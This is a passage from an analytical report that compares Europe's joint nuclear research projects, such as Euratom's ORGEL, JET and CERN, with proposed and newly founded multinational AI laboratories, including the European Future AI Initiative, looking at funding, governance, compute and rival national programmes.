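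Heads of government failed to agree on a site for JET in June 1977, and foreign ministers failed in September. In October the ministers accepted a plan for JET's management and staff, and on the 25th they chose Culham. Sheffield also notes that Britain had just helped West Germany end the hijacking of a Lufthansa aircraft at Mogadishu. The timing suggests that goodwill may have helped, but it does not prove that the rescue changed West Germany's position. Sheffield concluded that "the best site is the site chosen", provided it meets the minimum requirements.

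### JET's rules and what it achieved

The Council approved JET as a joint undertaking in May 1978. Europhysics News' *JET* (1979) called it the Communities' first, but power companies had already used that legal form, so it was only the first for a research project. Its statutes divided the cost as follows:

- Euratom paid 80 per cent.
- The UKAEA paid 10 per cent as host.
- Members with fusion association contracts shared the other 10 per cent, in proportion to what Euratom paid towards their associations.

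Britain also had to pay to prepare the site and take responsibility for dismantling the machine. As host it could not withdraw, although other members could do so after five years. The country that gained the jobs and buildings therefore accepted a larger share of the costs and risks. The formula also reduced the fair-return problem, because a laboratory that received more Euratom money for its own research had to contribute more.

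The undertaking was initially set up for twelve years, more than twice the maximum for an ordinary Euratom research programme. Its council decided by weighted vote, with five votes for the larger members and one each for Ireland and Luxembourg. A decision needed 26 votes, so no single member could block it. The director had sole authority over the project team, and members guaranteed that they would take back the staff they had sent. The financial rules for contracts had to favour the best technical and economic offer, though the director was also supposed to spread the work as widely as possible.

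Nearly all of this is the opposite of how Euratom ran ORGEL. The effect of the voting rule is especially clear because the same governments were involved throughout. They lost more than two years over the site while decisions had to be unanimous. Under majority voting, JET produced its first plasma on schedule, on 25 June 1983. The comparison is imperfect because choosing a site is more political than building a machine to an agreed design. Sheffield nonetheless advised the Americans to avoid vetoes if at all possible and to settle management, employment and site requirements at the start.

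By Sheffield's estimate, JET would cost 700 to 800 million dollars up to 1986, including operation. Its plasma chamber had a D-shaped cross-section 4.2 metres high, and its design allowed a current of up to 4.8 million amperes. In November 1991 JET achieved the world's first controlled release of fusion energy, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Milestones*. In 1997 it reached 16 megawatts of fusion power, about 65 per cent of the power used to heat the plasma:

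fusion power ÷ heating power = 0.65

A power station needs a ratio far above 1, because it loses energy converting heat into electricity and uses some of that electricity to run its magnets and heating systems. JET later set records for total energy from one pulse, with 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 megajoules (about 19 kilowatt-hours) in 2023. It stopped operating in December 2023, after forty years. It had met its goal of studying a plasma close to reactor conditions, but it was not designed to generate electricity.

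### CERN

CERN had a simpler purpose than Euratom. Its convention limits it to non-military fundamental research and requires it to publish its results. Twelve states founded it in 1954 to build accelerators that most of them could not have built alone. Members contribute according to their national income, and the laboratory does not have to divide its main machines among several countries. In an informal blog post that openly favours a similar laboratory for AI, Seifert reports that the founders considered Danish, Dutch, Swiss and French sites and quickly settled on Geneva.

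A particle accelerator also has no customers outside research. CERN did not have to sell anything to electricity companies, and a successful experiment did not take orders away from a member country's industry. CERN's managers thought this important. During the fusion talks, the British adviser Patrick Blackett warned that fusion went beyond basic research and could bring disputes over patents. CERN succeeded partly because it refused the kind of work that Euratom existed to do.

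### Is distance from the market the explanation?

JET and CERN were both far from the market, but they had too much else in common to show whether that was decisive. Each depended on a machine larger than any member had built for itself, and no member had a rival of the same size. Any of these conditions might explain why the partners stayed together. The table compares JET and CERN with ORGEL, Dragon and the two kinds of association.

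| Project | Close to a product? | Machine too costly for one member? | Established host? | Rival national projects among members? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORGEL | Yes | No | No | Yes | Stopped before a prototype |
| Breeder associations | Fairly | No | Yes | Yes | Useful facilities, then separate prototypes |
| Dragon | Fairly | No | Yes | Yes, in West Germany | Met its aims, no commercial series |
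| Fusion associations | No | No | Partly | Yes, but experimental | Continued through Euratom's crisis |
| JET | No | Probably | Yes | No | Met its aims after a long delay |
| CERN | No | Probably | No | No | Still operating |

The best evidence for the usual explanation comes from comparing the fusion and breeder associations, which used the same kind of contract in the same decade and included several of the same national bodies. The breeder partners, who expected to sell power stations, split into rival groups before their contracts expired, while the fusion partners, who had nothing to sell, eventually built JET together. France and West Germany planned competing breeders largely in the hope of winning a market, so rival machines are not really a separate explanation. But breeders also cost much more than the early fusion experiments, so governments had more money at stake.

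Distance from the market was not enough by itself, however. Fusion was at least as far from commercial use in 1958, when Britain rejected a joint programme, as it was in 1970, when Britain proposed one. By then the next machine had become much larger and Britain had lost much of its lead, which supports the explanation based on cost. Britain's approaching entry into the European Communities may also have mattered, and the evidence is not enough to separate the two influences.

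Countries probably shared these projects both because they were expensive and because they were far from the market. France built Phénix alone, and a large country could probably have paid for a machine like JET over ten or fifteen years. But it had less reason to pay alone for a machine that would produce knowledge other countries could use and nothing its own industry could sell.

CERN started without an established host laboratory, so a joint project can succeed without one. A strong host clearly helped Dragon, which was running by 1966 while ORGEL's test reactor was still under construction. But when Britain, the host, no longer wanted a high-temperature reactor, Dragon lost its largest contributor and soon closed.

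The usual explanation fits Dragon poorly, because the project did applied research on a power reactor, at a cost that any of the larger members could have met, and still lasted about sixteen years. It fits Chooz even less well, since the French and Belgian owners bought a commercial reactor together and sold the electricity. As with fusion, success in these projects would not have harmed an important partner. Dragon's members could use its fuel tests in their own reactors, and the owners of Chooz both wanted the same power station. ORGEL, by contrast, would have taken customers from reactors that France and West Germany were already developing. Competition between the joint project and its own members therefore explains more of the cases than the number of years to market, although the two often go together.

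Joint research also survives more easily when it is far from the market. Nobody had a fusion reactor to sell in 1969, so utilities could not reject one. Curli notes that critics have long questioned the scientific and commercial case for large fusion machines, and that political support and bureaucratic inertia helped keep them funded. In 1967 Bruno Brunelli, who led the Italian fusion group, already doubted that Europe should build one big machine. JET's results show that joint research could meet demanding technical goals, but not that Euratom's members would have agreed on a commercial reactor.

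They may eventually face that choice in fusion. Britain, which hosted JET for four decades, now plans its own prototype fusion power station, STEP, for the 2030s, according to Culham Campus' *Reaching for the stars*. Britain is pursuing a separate project partly because it left the European Union and Euratom in 2020, so STEP does not prove that fusion partners split once a product is near. But France and West Germany also moved from a shared experiment to national prototypes when they developed breeders.

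## Multinational AI laboratories proposed or founded by December 2026

European governments are now paying for joint AI research while supporting their own AI projects, much as they did with breeder reactors in the 1960s. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. They include every founder of Euratom except Belgium. Other plans range from a loose network of researchers to an international project with a monopoly on the most advanced systems.

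Most of these plans depend on compute, the computing power used to develop AI models. The best-known models are large language models, which produce text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so training one takes thousands of linked graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks or months. A laboratory developing the most advanced models needs compute for the final training run and for the many smaller experiments that come before it.

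### The European Future AI Initiative

The Élysée announced the EFAI research laboratory in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Seven European states are working with the European Commission and plan to create it by combining public compute with private investment. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the founders want to support work that needs more resources than a university team has but is too far from commercial use for many investors.

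EFAI will consist of two bodies. The states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets a group of EU members run a digital project together without waiting for the rest. The consortium will pool the states' compute with any that the EU provides. It will also own the laboratory, a non-profit European company that will recruit researchers, choose projects and divide the compute among those projects.

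Governments will therefore control the machines, while the laboratory's managers choose the research. Because the governments will own the company through the consortium, the managers' freedom will depend on rules that the founders have yet to settle. Each country must also complete its national procedures before it can join, a step that delayed Euratom's takeover of Ispra by several months.

An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research priorities and the rules for allocating public compute. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany's Max Planck network and Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, although Switzerland is not a founding state.

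EFAI plans to work on models of the physical world, new training methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. A model of the physical world is meant to predict how a scene will change after an action, such as a robot pushing a cup towards the edge of a table. These fields keep EFAI from competing directly with the companies that make chatbots, but European firms are active in them too. At the same Paris summit, the French AI company Mistral agreed to work with BMW and Siemens on AI models for designing vehicles and simulating their safety, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). EFAI's research could therefore overlap with work that its members' own companies hope to sell.

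The founders want EFAI to practise open science, but also to create companies when its results are ready for commercial use. They have not yet decided how to license its results and models. The licences will determine whether a university or company outside the project can use a model freely or has to wait for an EFAI start-up to sell it. Euratom's founders settled this in their founding treaty, which entitled companies in every member state to a licence.

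### How much money EFAI has

The Élysée values the resources for EFAI's first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners are to provide €800 million of that over five years, in money, compute and engineering help. Libnanews lists the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, among the founding partners. *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, in Poland's Super Express, attributes the whole sum to those two companies. The founders have not said how much of it the laboratory will receive in cash, which it needs to pay researchers.

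The seven states are also considering providing 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, but have not committed to it. It is unclear how this relates to the €1 billion. If the total is only slightly above €1 billion, about €200 million remains after the private contribution, or 40 cents for each of the 500 million GPU-hours. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, the public compute alone would be worth €1 billion. The headline figure therefore either uses a much lower price per hour or excludes most of the hours.

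Contributions in kind are hard to value because the donor usually sets the price. Constantin (2026), in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*, reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are making a similar donation, $2.4 billion in AI credits, to the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme to use AI in science. That is more than two and a half times the private pledge to EFAI. AMD is contributing to both, so its support for EFAI doesn't show a particular commitment to European independence.

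### What 100 million GPU-hours would provide

A year has 8,760 hours, so the proposed allocation is equivalent to

100,000,000 GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 11,400 GPUs running all year

EFAI's yearly allocation of computing time is large for a research laboratory. Meta used about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter language model released in 2024. EFAI's allocation would be enough for about three such training runs, if the processors were equally powerful and nobody used any of the time for other experiments.

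European companies already have compute on this scale. Mistral has financed a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GPUs, according to aicentral's newsletter article *Sovereign Compute*. Domyn, a lesser-known Italian company, has a cluster of 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres*. EFAI's seven governments are therefore considering less compute than one French company has financed, although the comparison is approximate because the processors differ.

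The largest centres planned in Europe are much bigger. The EU wants companies to build seven "AI gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, according to AP's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). One gigafactory could provide EFAI's whole yearly allocation in about six weeks (1,000 hours).

Concentrating the computing hours matters because the processors in a training run have to exchange results constantly. A hundred million hours spread across a dozen national computing centres would support many separate experiments, but might not allow one very large training run. The founders have not said which sites will provide the hours or how the states will divide them. If each state insists on supplying its share from its own machines, EFAI could have enough hours in total and still be unable to train a large model.

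The gap with the leading companies is far wider. According to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*, the major American technology companies plan to spend more than $600 billion on data centres in 2026. If EFAI's €1 billion lasts five years, it comes to about $230 million a year, which those companies would spend in less than four hours. This comparison exaggerates EFAI's disadvantage as a research laboratory, because the American total covers several companies and much of their compute serves paying customers. But those customers also help pay for new machines, and a non-profit laboratory has no comparable income.

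### The different meanings of "CERN for AI"

European politicians and researchers have used the phrase "CERN for AI" for several different projects. The European Commission at first promised a European AI Research Council modelled on CERN, according to Science|Business. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, used the comparison for InvestAI, a plan to finance gigafactories. She called this public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" because scientists and companies of all sizes could use it to develop very large models (European Commission, 2025).

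A gigafactory has only a limited resemblance to CERN, because it is a data centre, not a laboratory with its own research. A company builds it with public help, and other organisations use it. Governments and the EU are offering up to €10 billion for the seven sites, and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Eighteen member states are taking part. Companies had until 12 November 2026 to apply, and construction of the first sites should start in 2027.

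The Commission's research scheme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), is closer to CERN in purpose but has no central laboratory. CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* describes it as a distributed network with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. In October 2026 the Commission began asking companies and foundations to contribute too. Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and others have promised support, which can include access to models, compute, data or training, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*.

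RAISE may help scientists use AI in their own fields. Under the scheme, for example, Mistral and CERN plan to build what the Commission describes as the largest foundation model in physics, a general model that researchers can adapt to different tasks. But €107 million spread across a network cannot buy the concentrated compute that a frontier laboratory needs, and companies that donate access to their models keep control of them.

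### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

*Building CERN for AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes an institution with first-rate researchers, large resources and the freedom to choose its own research. Its aim would be to develop AI systems that people can trust. CFG presents the institution as one answer to problems that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, identified in European technology, including scattered investment and too little venture capital.

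CFG later applied much of this thinking to an actual project. Its *Frontier AI initiative* describes a public-private non-profit laboratory that France, Germany and the Commission intended to launch in the first quarter of 2026. The sponsors wanted it to be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world and to "develop models that push the frontiers of AI". EFAI has a similar structure and the same three sponsors among its backers, so it may have grown out of this plan. If so, the launch slipped by at least eight months and the ambitions changed, because EFAI emphasises research beyond language models.

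CFG's main argument for a non-profit is that commercial laboratories have to release products constantly to keep up with competitors. A public laboratory could spend longer making AI reliable, so that users can understand and control it and it still works when conditions change. It could also try methods with a small chance of a large success, then pass the best results to private companies. CFG sees RAISE as a way to coordinate existing research, and the new laboratory as the place for work that needs close supervision, such as research with military uses.

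That last task would be difficult for EFAI. CFG wants strong protection against espionage because the laboratory's research would be valuable to foreign governments and companies, while EFAI's founders want open science. A laboratory can publish some results and keep others secret, but its members would have to agree on which. Governments with companies in the field might disagree for commercial as well as security reasons.

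CFG also wants the laboratory to make decisions without relying on consensus. It recommends a board with both technical and political members, and teams that mix nationalities so that compute and money go to the most promising projects. Mixed teams might make it harder for each country to claim a project as its own, but finance ministries could still track where the money went.

Money is the weakest part of the case. CFG cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that, from 2027, only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to carry out frontier training. It also gives a growth rate of 3.5 times a year for the cost of developing a frontier model. CFG concludes that Europe has to act quickly, but the same figure suggests that an early start would soon lose its value without rapidly growing funds. If costs kept rising at that rate, then after four years a budget that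 once paid for a whole frontier model would pay for

1 ÷ 3.5⁴ ≈ 1/150

of a new one. Costs can't rise that fast indefinitely, and a laboratory might find a cheaper method. Still, a fixed five-year budget fits a research programme much better than an attempt to match the leading companies.

### National companies and national programmes

EFAI's members have kept their own plans. In December 2025 Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND) announced the Next Frontier AI Initiative. SPRIND's *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025) defines frontier laboratories as companies that both do research and sell products. Germany is therefore supporting both a commercial route to frontier AI and a joint non-profit laboratory.

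In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced a €109 billion investment plan for AI in France, according to Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan*. He compared it to Stargate, a $500 billion American project involving OpenAI. The French national plan is about a hundred times the size of EFAI's announced resources, though such announcements usually combine investments at very different stages.

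Electricity capacity is a better measure of what France has built. In a post of 1 December 2026, reproduced in enikos.gr's *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026), Macron wrote that French data-centre projects had reserved 25 gigawatts of power. The data centres in place at the end of 2025 had only 0.9 gigawatts. Mistral alone wants one gigawatt in Europe by 2030 and is considering sites in Germany, according to HeadTopics' *Industrie*, a summary of a newspaper report.

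Mistral is also the clearest example of a company that could compete with a joint laboratory. At the Paris summit, Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, announced their own cross-border project to provide European compute for frontier models, on the same day that the French and Dutch governments launched EFAI. ASML already owned 11 per cent of Mistral, according to ABP Live's *Germany, France Join Forces To Build European AI Powerhouse*.

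The Commission has another candidate in EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn. In June 2026 it chose EUROPA to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports. EUROPA receives up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputing network, for one year. The consortium also includes Fraunhofer, a large German research organisation, but not Mistral.

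Aicentral overstates the concentration when it objects that Europe now depends on a single consortium, with nothing to fall back on if it fails. Mistral is developing models separately, and at least 97.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity remains available for other work. The opposite criticism, that the Commission picked one winner but gave it only a small part of the shared machines, seems stronger.

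France and Germany have also agreed on a smaller project, a joint AI centre planned by their public research institutes, Inria and DFKI. The centre was due to begin work by the end of 2026, with offices in both countries. It will compete with EFAI, RAISE, EUROPA and the national programmes for a limited number of experienced researchers, though it could also train new ones.

### Could middle powers build a laboratory together?

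A European laboratory might attract other middle powers, wealthy countries with good universities but no leading AI company. CFG suggests inviting Britain, Canada and Switzerland, which could contribute money, infrastructure and unusually strong researchers. More members would share the cost of a large training run, and none would have to rely entirely on American or Chinese companies.

In June 2026, Anthropic cut off foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models, on the orders of the US government, which was concerned that the models could find weaknesses in software. Clubic describes the restriction as temporary, but it strengthened the case for a multinational laboratory by showing governments that a foreign supplier could withdraw a service their hospitals or ministries might depend on.

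A joint laboratory would give its members their own models, but would not make them fully independent. The EU relies on foreign companies for many of its data-centre components, and its five largest cloud providers are American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the gigafactories. An American ban on chip exports could therefore stop a middle-power laboratory from expanding, though the laboratory could keep using the chips and models it already had.

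Europeans have some influence over the suppliers. ASML is the world's largest producer of the machines that print circuits onto chips, so American chip companies depend on European equipment too. It is uncertain whether governments would use this influence in a dispute, because restricting ASML's sales would also hurt a European company and might provoke further restrictions.

High running costs would be a problem even without a dispute. AP reports that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. A coalition could build where power is cheaper, but the other countries paying for the laboratory would then have to accept that the host got the building and most of the jobs.

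Private companies have started to combine across these borders. In April 2026 the Canadian company Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, one of Germany's best-known AI companies. The purchase pooled some of the resources that a joint public laboratory would need, without a treaty or a dispute over location. It also put a company that Germans had seen as a national alternative under foreign ownership, an outcome that supporters of public laboratories fear.

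These doubts matter less if the laboratory's members want a fallback in case they lose access to American AI, because a model somewhat behind the frontier could still run public services. To lead, they would need to spend on the scale of the largest companies, and adding Canada or Switzerland to EFAI's founders would not by itself come close to providing that much money.

### An international project with no rivals

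In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a much more restrictive design, based on Intelsat, the international organisation that governments created in 1964 to run a shared system of communications satellites. Founding members would set up one project to develop frontier AI, with the United States holding a majority of the votes. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

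The American majority would prevent the deadlock that can follow when every member has a veto, and it would give the country with the strongest companies a reason to join. The other founders would get a share in the project and some influence over it, but the United States could outvote all of them together on any question decided by simple majority. They might still accept that if they expected American companies to develop the same systems without them.

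The ban would be harder to agree on, because American companies have the most to lose from it. After spending hundreds of billions of dollars on their own data centres, they would have to move their frontier work into the international project or limit themselves to less advanced models. Governments would also need a clear definition of frontier training. The most obvious choice is a limit on the compute used in a training run, but members would have to revise it regularly as better methods let developers do more with the same compute.

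If China stayed out of the agreement and continued to train frontier models, American companies could argue that the ban was holding back only the agreement's members. MacAskill's design therefore depends on broad membership, or on members controlling enough of the chip supply to restrain non-members.

It is also the only one of these plans that would stop members and their companies from competing with the joint project.

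| Plan | What members would share | Stage in December 2026 | May members and their firms build rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE | A research network and donated tools | Operating | Yes |
| AI gigafactories | Data centres | Construction due from 2027 | Yes, and rivals could use the data centres |
| EUROPA | Compute for one open model | Developer chosen | Yes |
| EFAI | Compute and a non-profit laboratory | Launched, not yet operating | Yes, and several already do |
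| CFG's laboratory | Research on reliable and sensitive AI | Proposal | Yes |
| MacAskill's project | All frontier development | Proposal | No, at the frontier |

The European plans were easier to start because nobody had to give anything up to join. Macron could launch EFAI and promote Mistral's frontier project at the same summit, and Germany could keep its own initiative. The governments can still put their best researchers, compute and money into national projects instead.

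## Could a multinational AI laboratory stay at the frontier? The cases applied

EFAI's founders can keep their best researchers and machines for national projects, as Euratom's members did. The table compares eight joint nuclear projects on this and five other factors that may explain how they turned out.

| Project | Money relative to rivals | Members' rival programmes | Speed of decision | Fair return | Committed customer | Strong host | Result |
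|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORGEL | Similar to some national reactor projects | Yes | Slow | Applied within the project | No | No | No prototype |
| Breeder associations | Similar to the American programme | Yes | Fairly quick | Eased by funding national laboratories | No | Yes | Useful facilities, no common reactor |
| Dragon | Enough for a test reactor | In West Germany | Quick at first | Britain got back more than it paid | No | Yes, until 1975 | Met technical aims, no series |
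| Fusion associations | Far behind the American programme at first | Experiments only | Mixed | Italy complained | Not needed | Partly | Survived Euratom's crisis |
| JET | Enough for a machine larger than any member's | None of its size | Slow over the site, then on time | Host paid extra | Not needed | Yes | Met technical aims |
| CERN | Enough for machines larger than any member's | None of its size | Quick | Not applied to the main machines | Not needed | No | Still operating |
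| Chooz | Enough for a bought design | French graphite reactors | Quick | Equal shares | Yes | Yes | Sold electricity for 24 years |
| Superphénix | Enough for one large plant | West German breeders | Slow to agree | German orders matched RWE's share | Yes | Yes | Built, but often out of service |

Whether members had strong rival programmes comes closest to separating the successes from the failures. JET and CERN had no rival of their own size among the members, while ORGEL and the breeder associations had strong ones and ended without a common reactor. Chooz succeeded while France was still building graphite reactors, but EDF, which owned half of the station, wanted experience with the American type and would lose nothing if it worked well.

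A committed customer also mattered for projects that had to sell electricity. Utilities agreed to own Chooz and Superphénix before they were built, but ORGEL never found a buyer. The other factors are less clearly related to how the projects turned out. ORGEL failed although it was not obviously short of money. JET was built even though its governments argued about its site for more than two years, and fusion research survived a quarrel over fair return. CERN began without an established laboratory, while Dragon had a strong host and closed when that host lost interest.

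Eight cases prove very little, because even if each of the six factors were simply present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the table has at most eight of them. The cases also overlap, since many of the same governments took part and cheap light-water reactors outcompeted almost every alternative, joint or national. The result also depends on how success is defined. Dragon, JET and CERN met their technical aims, but no project in the table led to a series of commercial reactors, so the table can't show what would have produced one. An AI laboratory at the frontier would have to succeed again with every generation of models, and only CERN has done anything like that.

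Writers on AI governance have paid less attention to Euratom than to other nuclear precedents, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency and CERN. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this literature and reports common objections to an atomic-energy agency for AI, including that AI moves faster than institutions can respond and that private companies play a large part in it. Both objections apply to Euratom as a model. No published work appears to apply Euratom's reactor record to AI, so the inferences below are new and specialists have not tested them.

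### Money and rival programmes

Euratom spent more than a tenth of the six countries' civil nuclear research money. EFAI's announced resources, spread over five years, come to less than 0.04 per cent of what the major American technology companies plan to spend on data centres in 2026. Relative to these benchmarks, Euratom's funding was roughly 300 times as large as EFAI's. The comparison is crude because much of the American spending serves paying customers, but no reasonable correction would close the gap.

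CFG asked for far more in its blueprint, €30–35 billion over the first three years. That is at least fifty times EFAI's yearly rate but only about 2 per cent of the American total. CFG wanted an institution that could one day advance the most capable systems and would help Europe's economy and security in the meantime. It did not expect the laboratory to lead from the start.

Europe also starts with little AI compute. Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* cites one group's estimate that Europe hosts 5 per cent of the world's total and the United States 80 per cent.

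Money is therefore a bigger obstacle for EFAI than it was for ORGEL. The six Euratom countries together spent almost as much on civil nuclear research as the American government did, so they could have paid for a competitive reactor if they had agreed on one. EFAI's members would need to agree and also find a much larger budget. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) thinks that a determined group of democracies could plausibly find the money, energy and talent, but only by treating the project as a strategic necessity and ignoring its commercial return. He is a sceptic, and accepts that some readers will take his plan as proof that the project could never work.

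EFAI's members also have rival programmes. France has Mistral, Germany has SPRIND's initiative, and Italy has Domyn. According to Boursorama, the European Commission is preparing a technology fund that could buy shares in AI companies, so it could end up supporting a joint laboratory while owning part of the laboratory's competitors. Euratom had a milder form of this conflict when it subsidised light-water power stations while developing ORGEL.

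### What three lost years would cost

Leny estimated that ORGEL lost at least three years to resistance over its test reactor. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, gives an idea of what a similar delay would mean in AI. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts recent progress at the frontier at about 15 points a year, so three years would cost

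3 × 15 = 45 points

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8. Its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167 in Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A laboratory 45 points behind would trail by more than the 41.2 points between those two models.

That conclusion depends on the recent pace continuing. A later Epoch estimate of 14 points a year gives a loss of 42 points, only just more than the gap. Progress was slower at first, so the average from GPT-4 to Astra was about 12 points a year, and at that rate the loss over three years would be smaller than the gap. The calculation also counts all three of Leny's years, though one of them is doubtful. Losing two years would mean a loss of 30 points, still more than the difference between Astra and o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Finally, the calculation assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale.

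The weakest assumption is that a late start becomes a permanent lag. A laboratory that opens three years late can use what others have published, buy newer chips and avoid some of their mistakes. But it can't recover the users and revenue its rivals gained in the meantime, and at the growth rate of 3.5 times a year that CFG cites, training a frontier model would cost about 43 times as much after three years.

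The years ORGEL lost probably mattered less than the same delay would at an AI laboratory, whose models can fall behind within a year. The light-water stations on sale in 1969 belonged to the same family as those of 1958, and a utility expected to run each one for decades.

EFAI may already have lost some time. If it grew out of the laboratory that CFG expected in early 2026, the eight-month delay before its launch set it back about ten index points. Super Express reports that the laboratory will not begin work until 2027.

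Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special representative for industrial AI, thinks Europe has about 12 to 18 months to speed up, according to UNN's *EU official sounds the alarm over Europe falling behind in AI* (2026). The Euratom Commission took more than 14 months just to decide whether to build ESSOR.

### Contracts, customers and a host

A frontier laboratory spends much of its money on chips from foreign suppliers, so governments may have less work to divide among their own companies than they did with ESSOR. They can still argue over the data centre and any start-ups. EFAI plans to create companies from its research, and a government that paid for that research might see the jobs and taxes go to a neighbour.

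Countries could pool GPU-hours from their national computing centres and each keep its own machines, but JET is a better example for large training runs. The partners put the whole machine in one place, and Britain paid an extra 10 per cent as host.

EFAI has no committed customer either. The seven governments could become customers by promising to use its models in ministries and hospitals. Their launch plans deal mainly with supplying compute and do not specify who will use the results. A government would hesitate to commit to a model that has not been trained yet. Ontario Hydro took a similar risk with CANDU, but it had helped to develop the reactor and knew what it was getting.

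The laboratory also has to recruit its own staff, although it may draw on strong institutions such as Germany's Max Planck institutes and France's Inria. Many good scientists avoided Ispra because they doubted that Euratom had a future. EFAI's private partners have made five-year pledges, the same length as a Euratom programme. AI companies can also offer researchers shares and higher pay.

### Is a field nobody has taken a good choice?

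EFAI plans to study models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science instead of competing directly on chatbots. The Euratom Commission reasoned similarly in 1959, when it chose organic cooling because other programmes already covered the alternatives. CFG's blueprint makes this a general rule for a joint laboratory, which would take on problems that universities and companies are unlikely to pursue without it.

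This did not protect ORGEL from competition, because utilities wanted cheap electricity and cared little which liquid cooled the reactor. EFAI could have the same problem. If it develops a model that controls factory robots, that model will compete with anything Siemens or Mistral sells to the same factory, even if the science behind it is very different.

The laboratory may face strong competition in its chosen fields anyway. According to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, the European laboratory's early priorities included reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with many steps. The leading companies already work intensively on both. EFAI's launch plans put more weight on the physical world, though its research on training methods could still include reinforcement learning.

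The choice still has better scientific grounds than the choice of ORGEL did. Snabe argues that AI for the physical world needs engineering expertise and industrial data as well as chips, and that Europe has the expertise and the data. He chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which would benefit from such a policy, but Europe's manufacturers do have data that an American chatbot company would find hard to collect.

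Successful AI research is also easier to use elsewhere than successful reactor research. ORGEL's carbide fuel was one of its best results, but Leny and Orlowski report that carbide was completely incompatible with water, so it was useless in the light-water reactors that utilities were buying. By contrast, a better way to train a robot's model might improve other models.

An unusual field can also miss out on improvements made elsewhere. Leny and Orlowski thought that water-cooled heavy-water reactors could benefit from the huge effort on light-water reactors, while organic-cooled ones could not. EFAI is in a better position here because models of the physical world can run on the same processors as language models and use much of the same software.

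EFAI can also spread its risks. CFG would accept a laboratory in which only a tenth of the programmes met their goals, if those few had very large effects. ORGEL spent most of its money on one design and the facilities to test it. EFAI's directors have not chosen their first programmes yet, so they can start several and stop the weak ones early.

EFAI's fields are therefore a reasonable scientific bet, and more promising than ORGEL's choice of coolant. But they are a poor route to the frontier of general-purpose models unless research on the physical world produces the next big advance.

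### Where reactors and AI differ

Much of ORGEL's competition came from reactors that member governments were paying for. EFAI's strongest rivals are American companies, which European governments have no reason to protect. That should make agreement easier, since France and Germany would both gain from a European alternative. The cases still overlap, because France also wants Mistral to succeed, and ORGEL also faced American competition, as its potential customers were buying light-water reactors based on two American companies' designs.

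Companies are also difficult rivals for a public laboratory. They can move money without asking seven governments, and their customers help pay for the next model. But a joint project could hire them. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes that member states contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do almost all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Contracting would give the project an experienced team at once, but that team would know its value to other buyers. Leicht notes that xAI, an American company near the frontier, has begun renting its compute to Anthropic.

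An AI laboratory can also buy or rent most of the equipment it needs. Euratom spent more than four years building ESSOR because no existing reactor in the six countries could test a full ORGEL channel. An AI laboratory could begin experiments on rented processors within weeks and so avoid one of ORGEL's worst delays.

The laboratory's competitors can rent processors too, and can afford many more of them. Dada writes in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* that chips are so scarce that they go first to American buyers with confirmed orders. A European laboratory would therefore have to place large orders before its governments had seen any results. The United States could also restrict exports. Being able to buy compute saves construction time but makes the laboratory's lack of money more serious.

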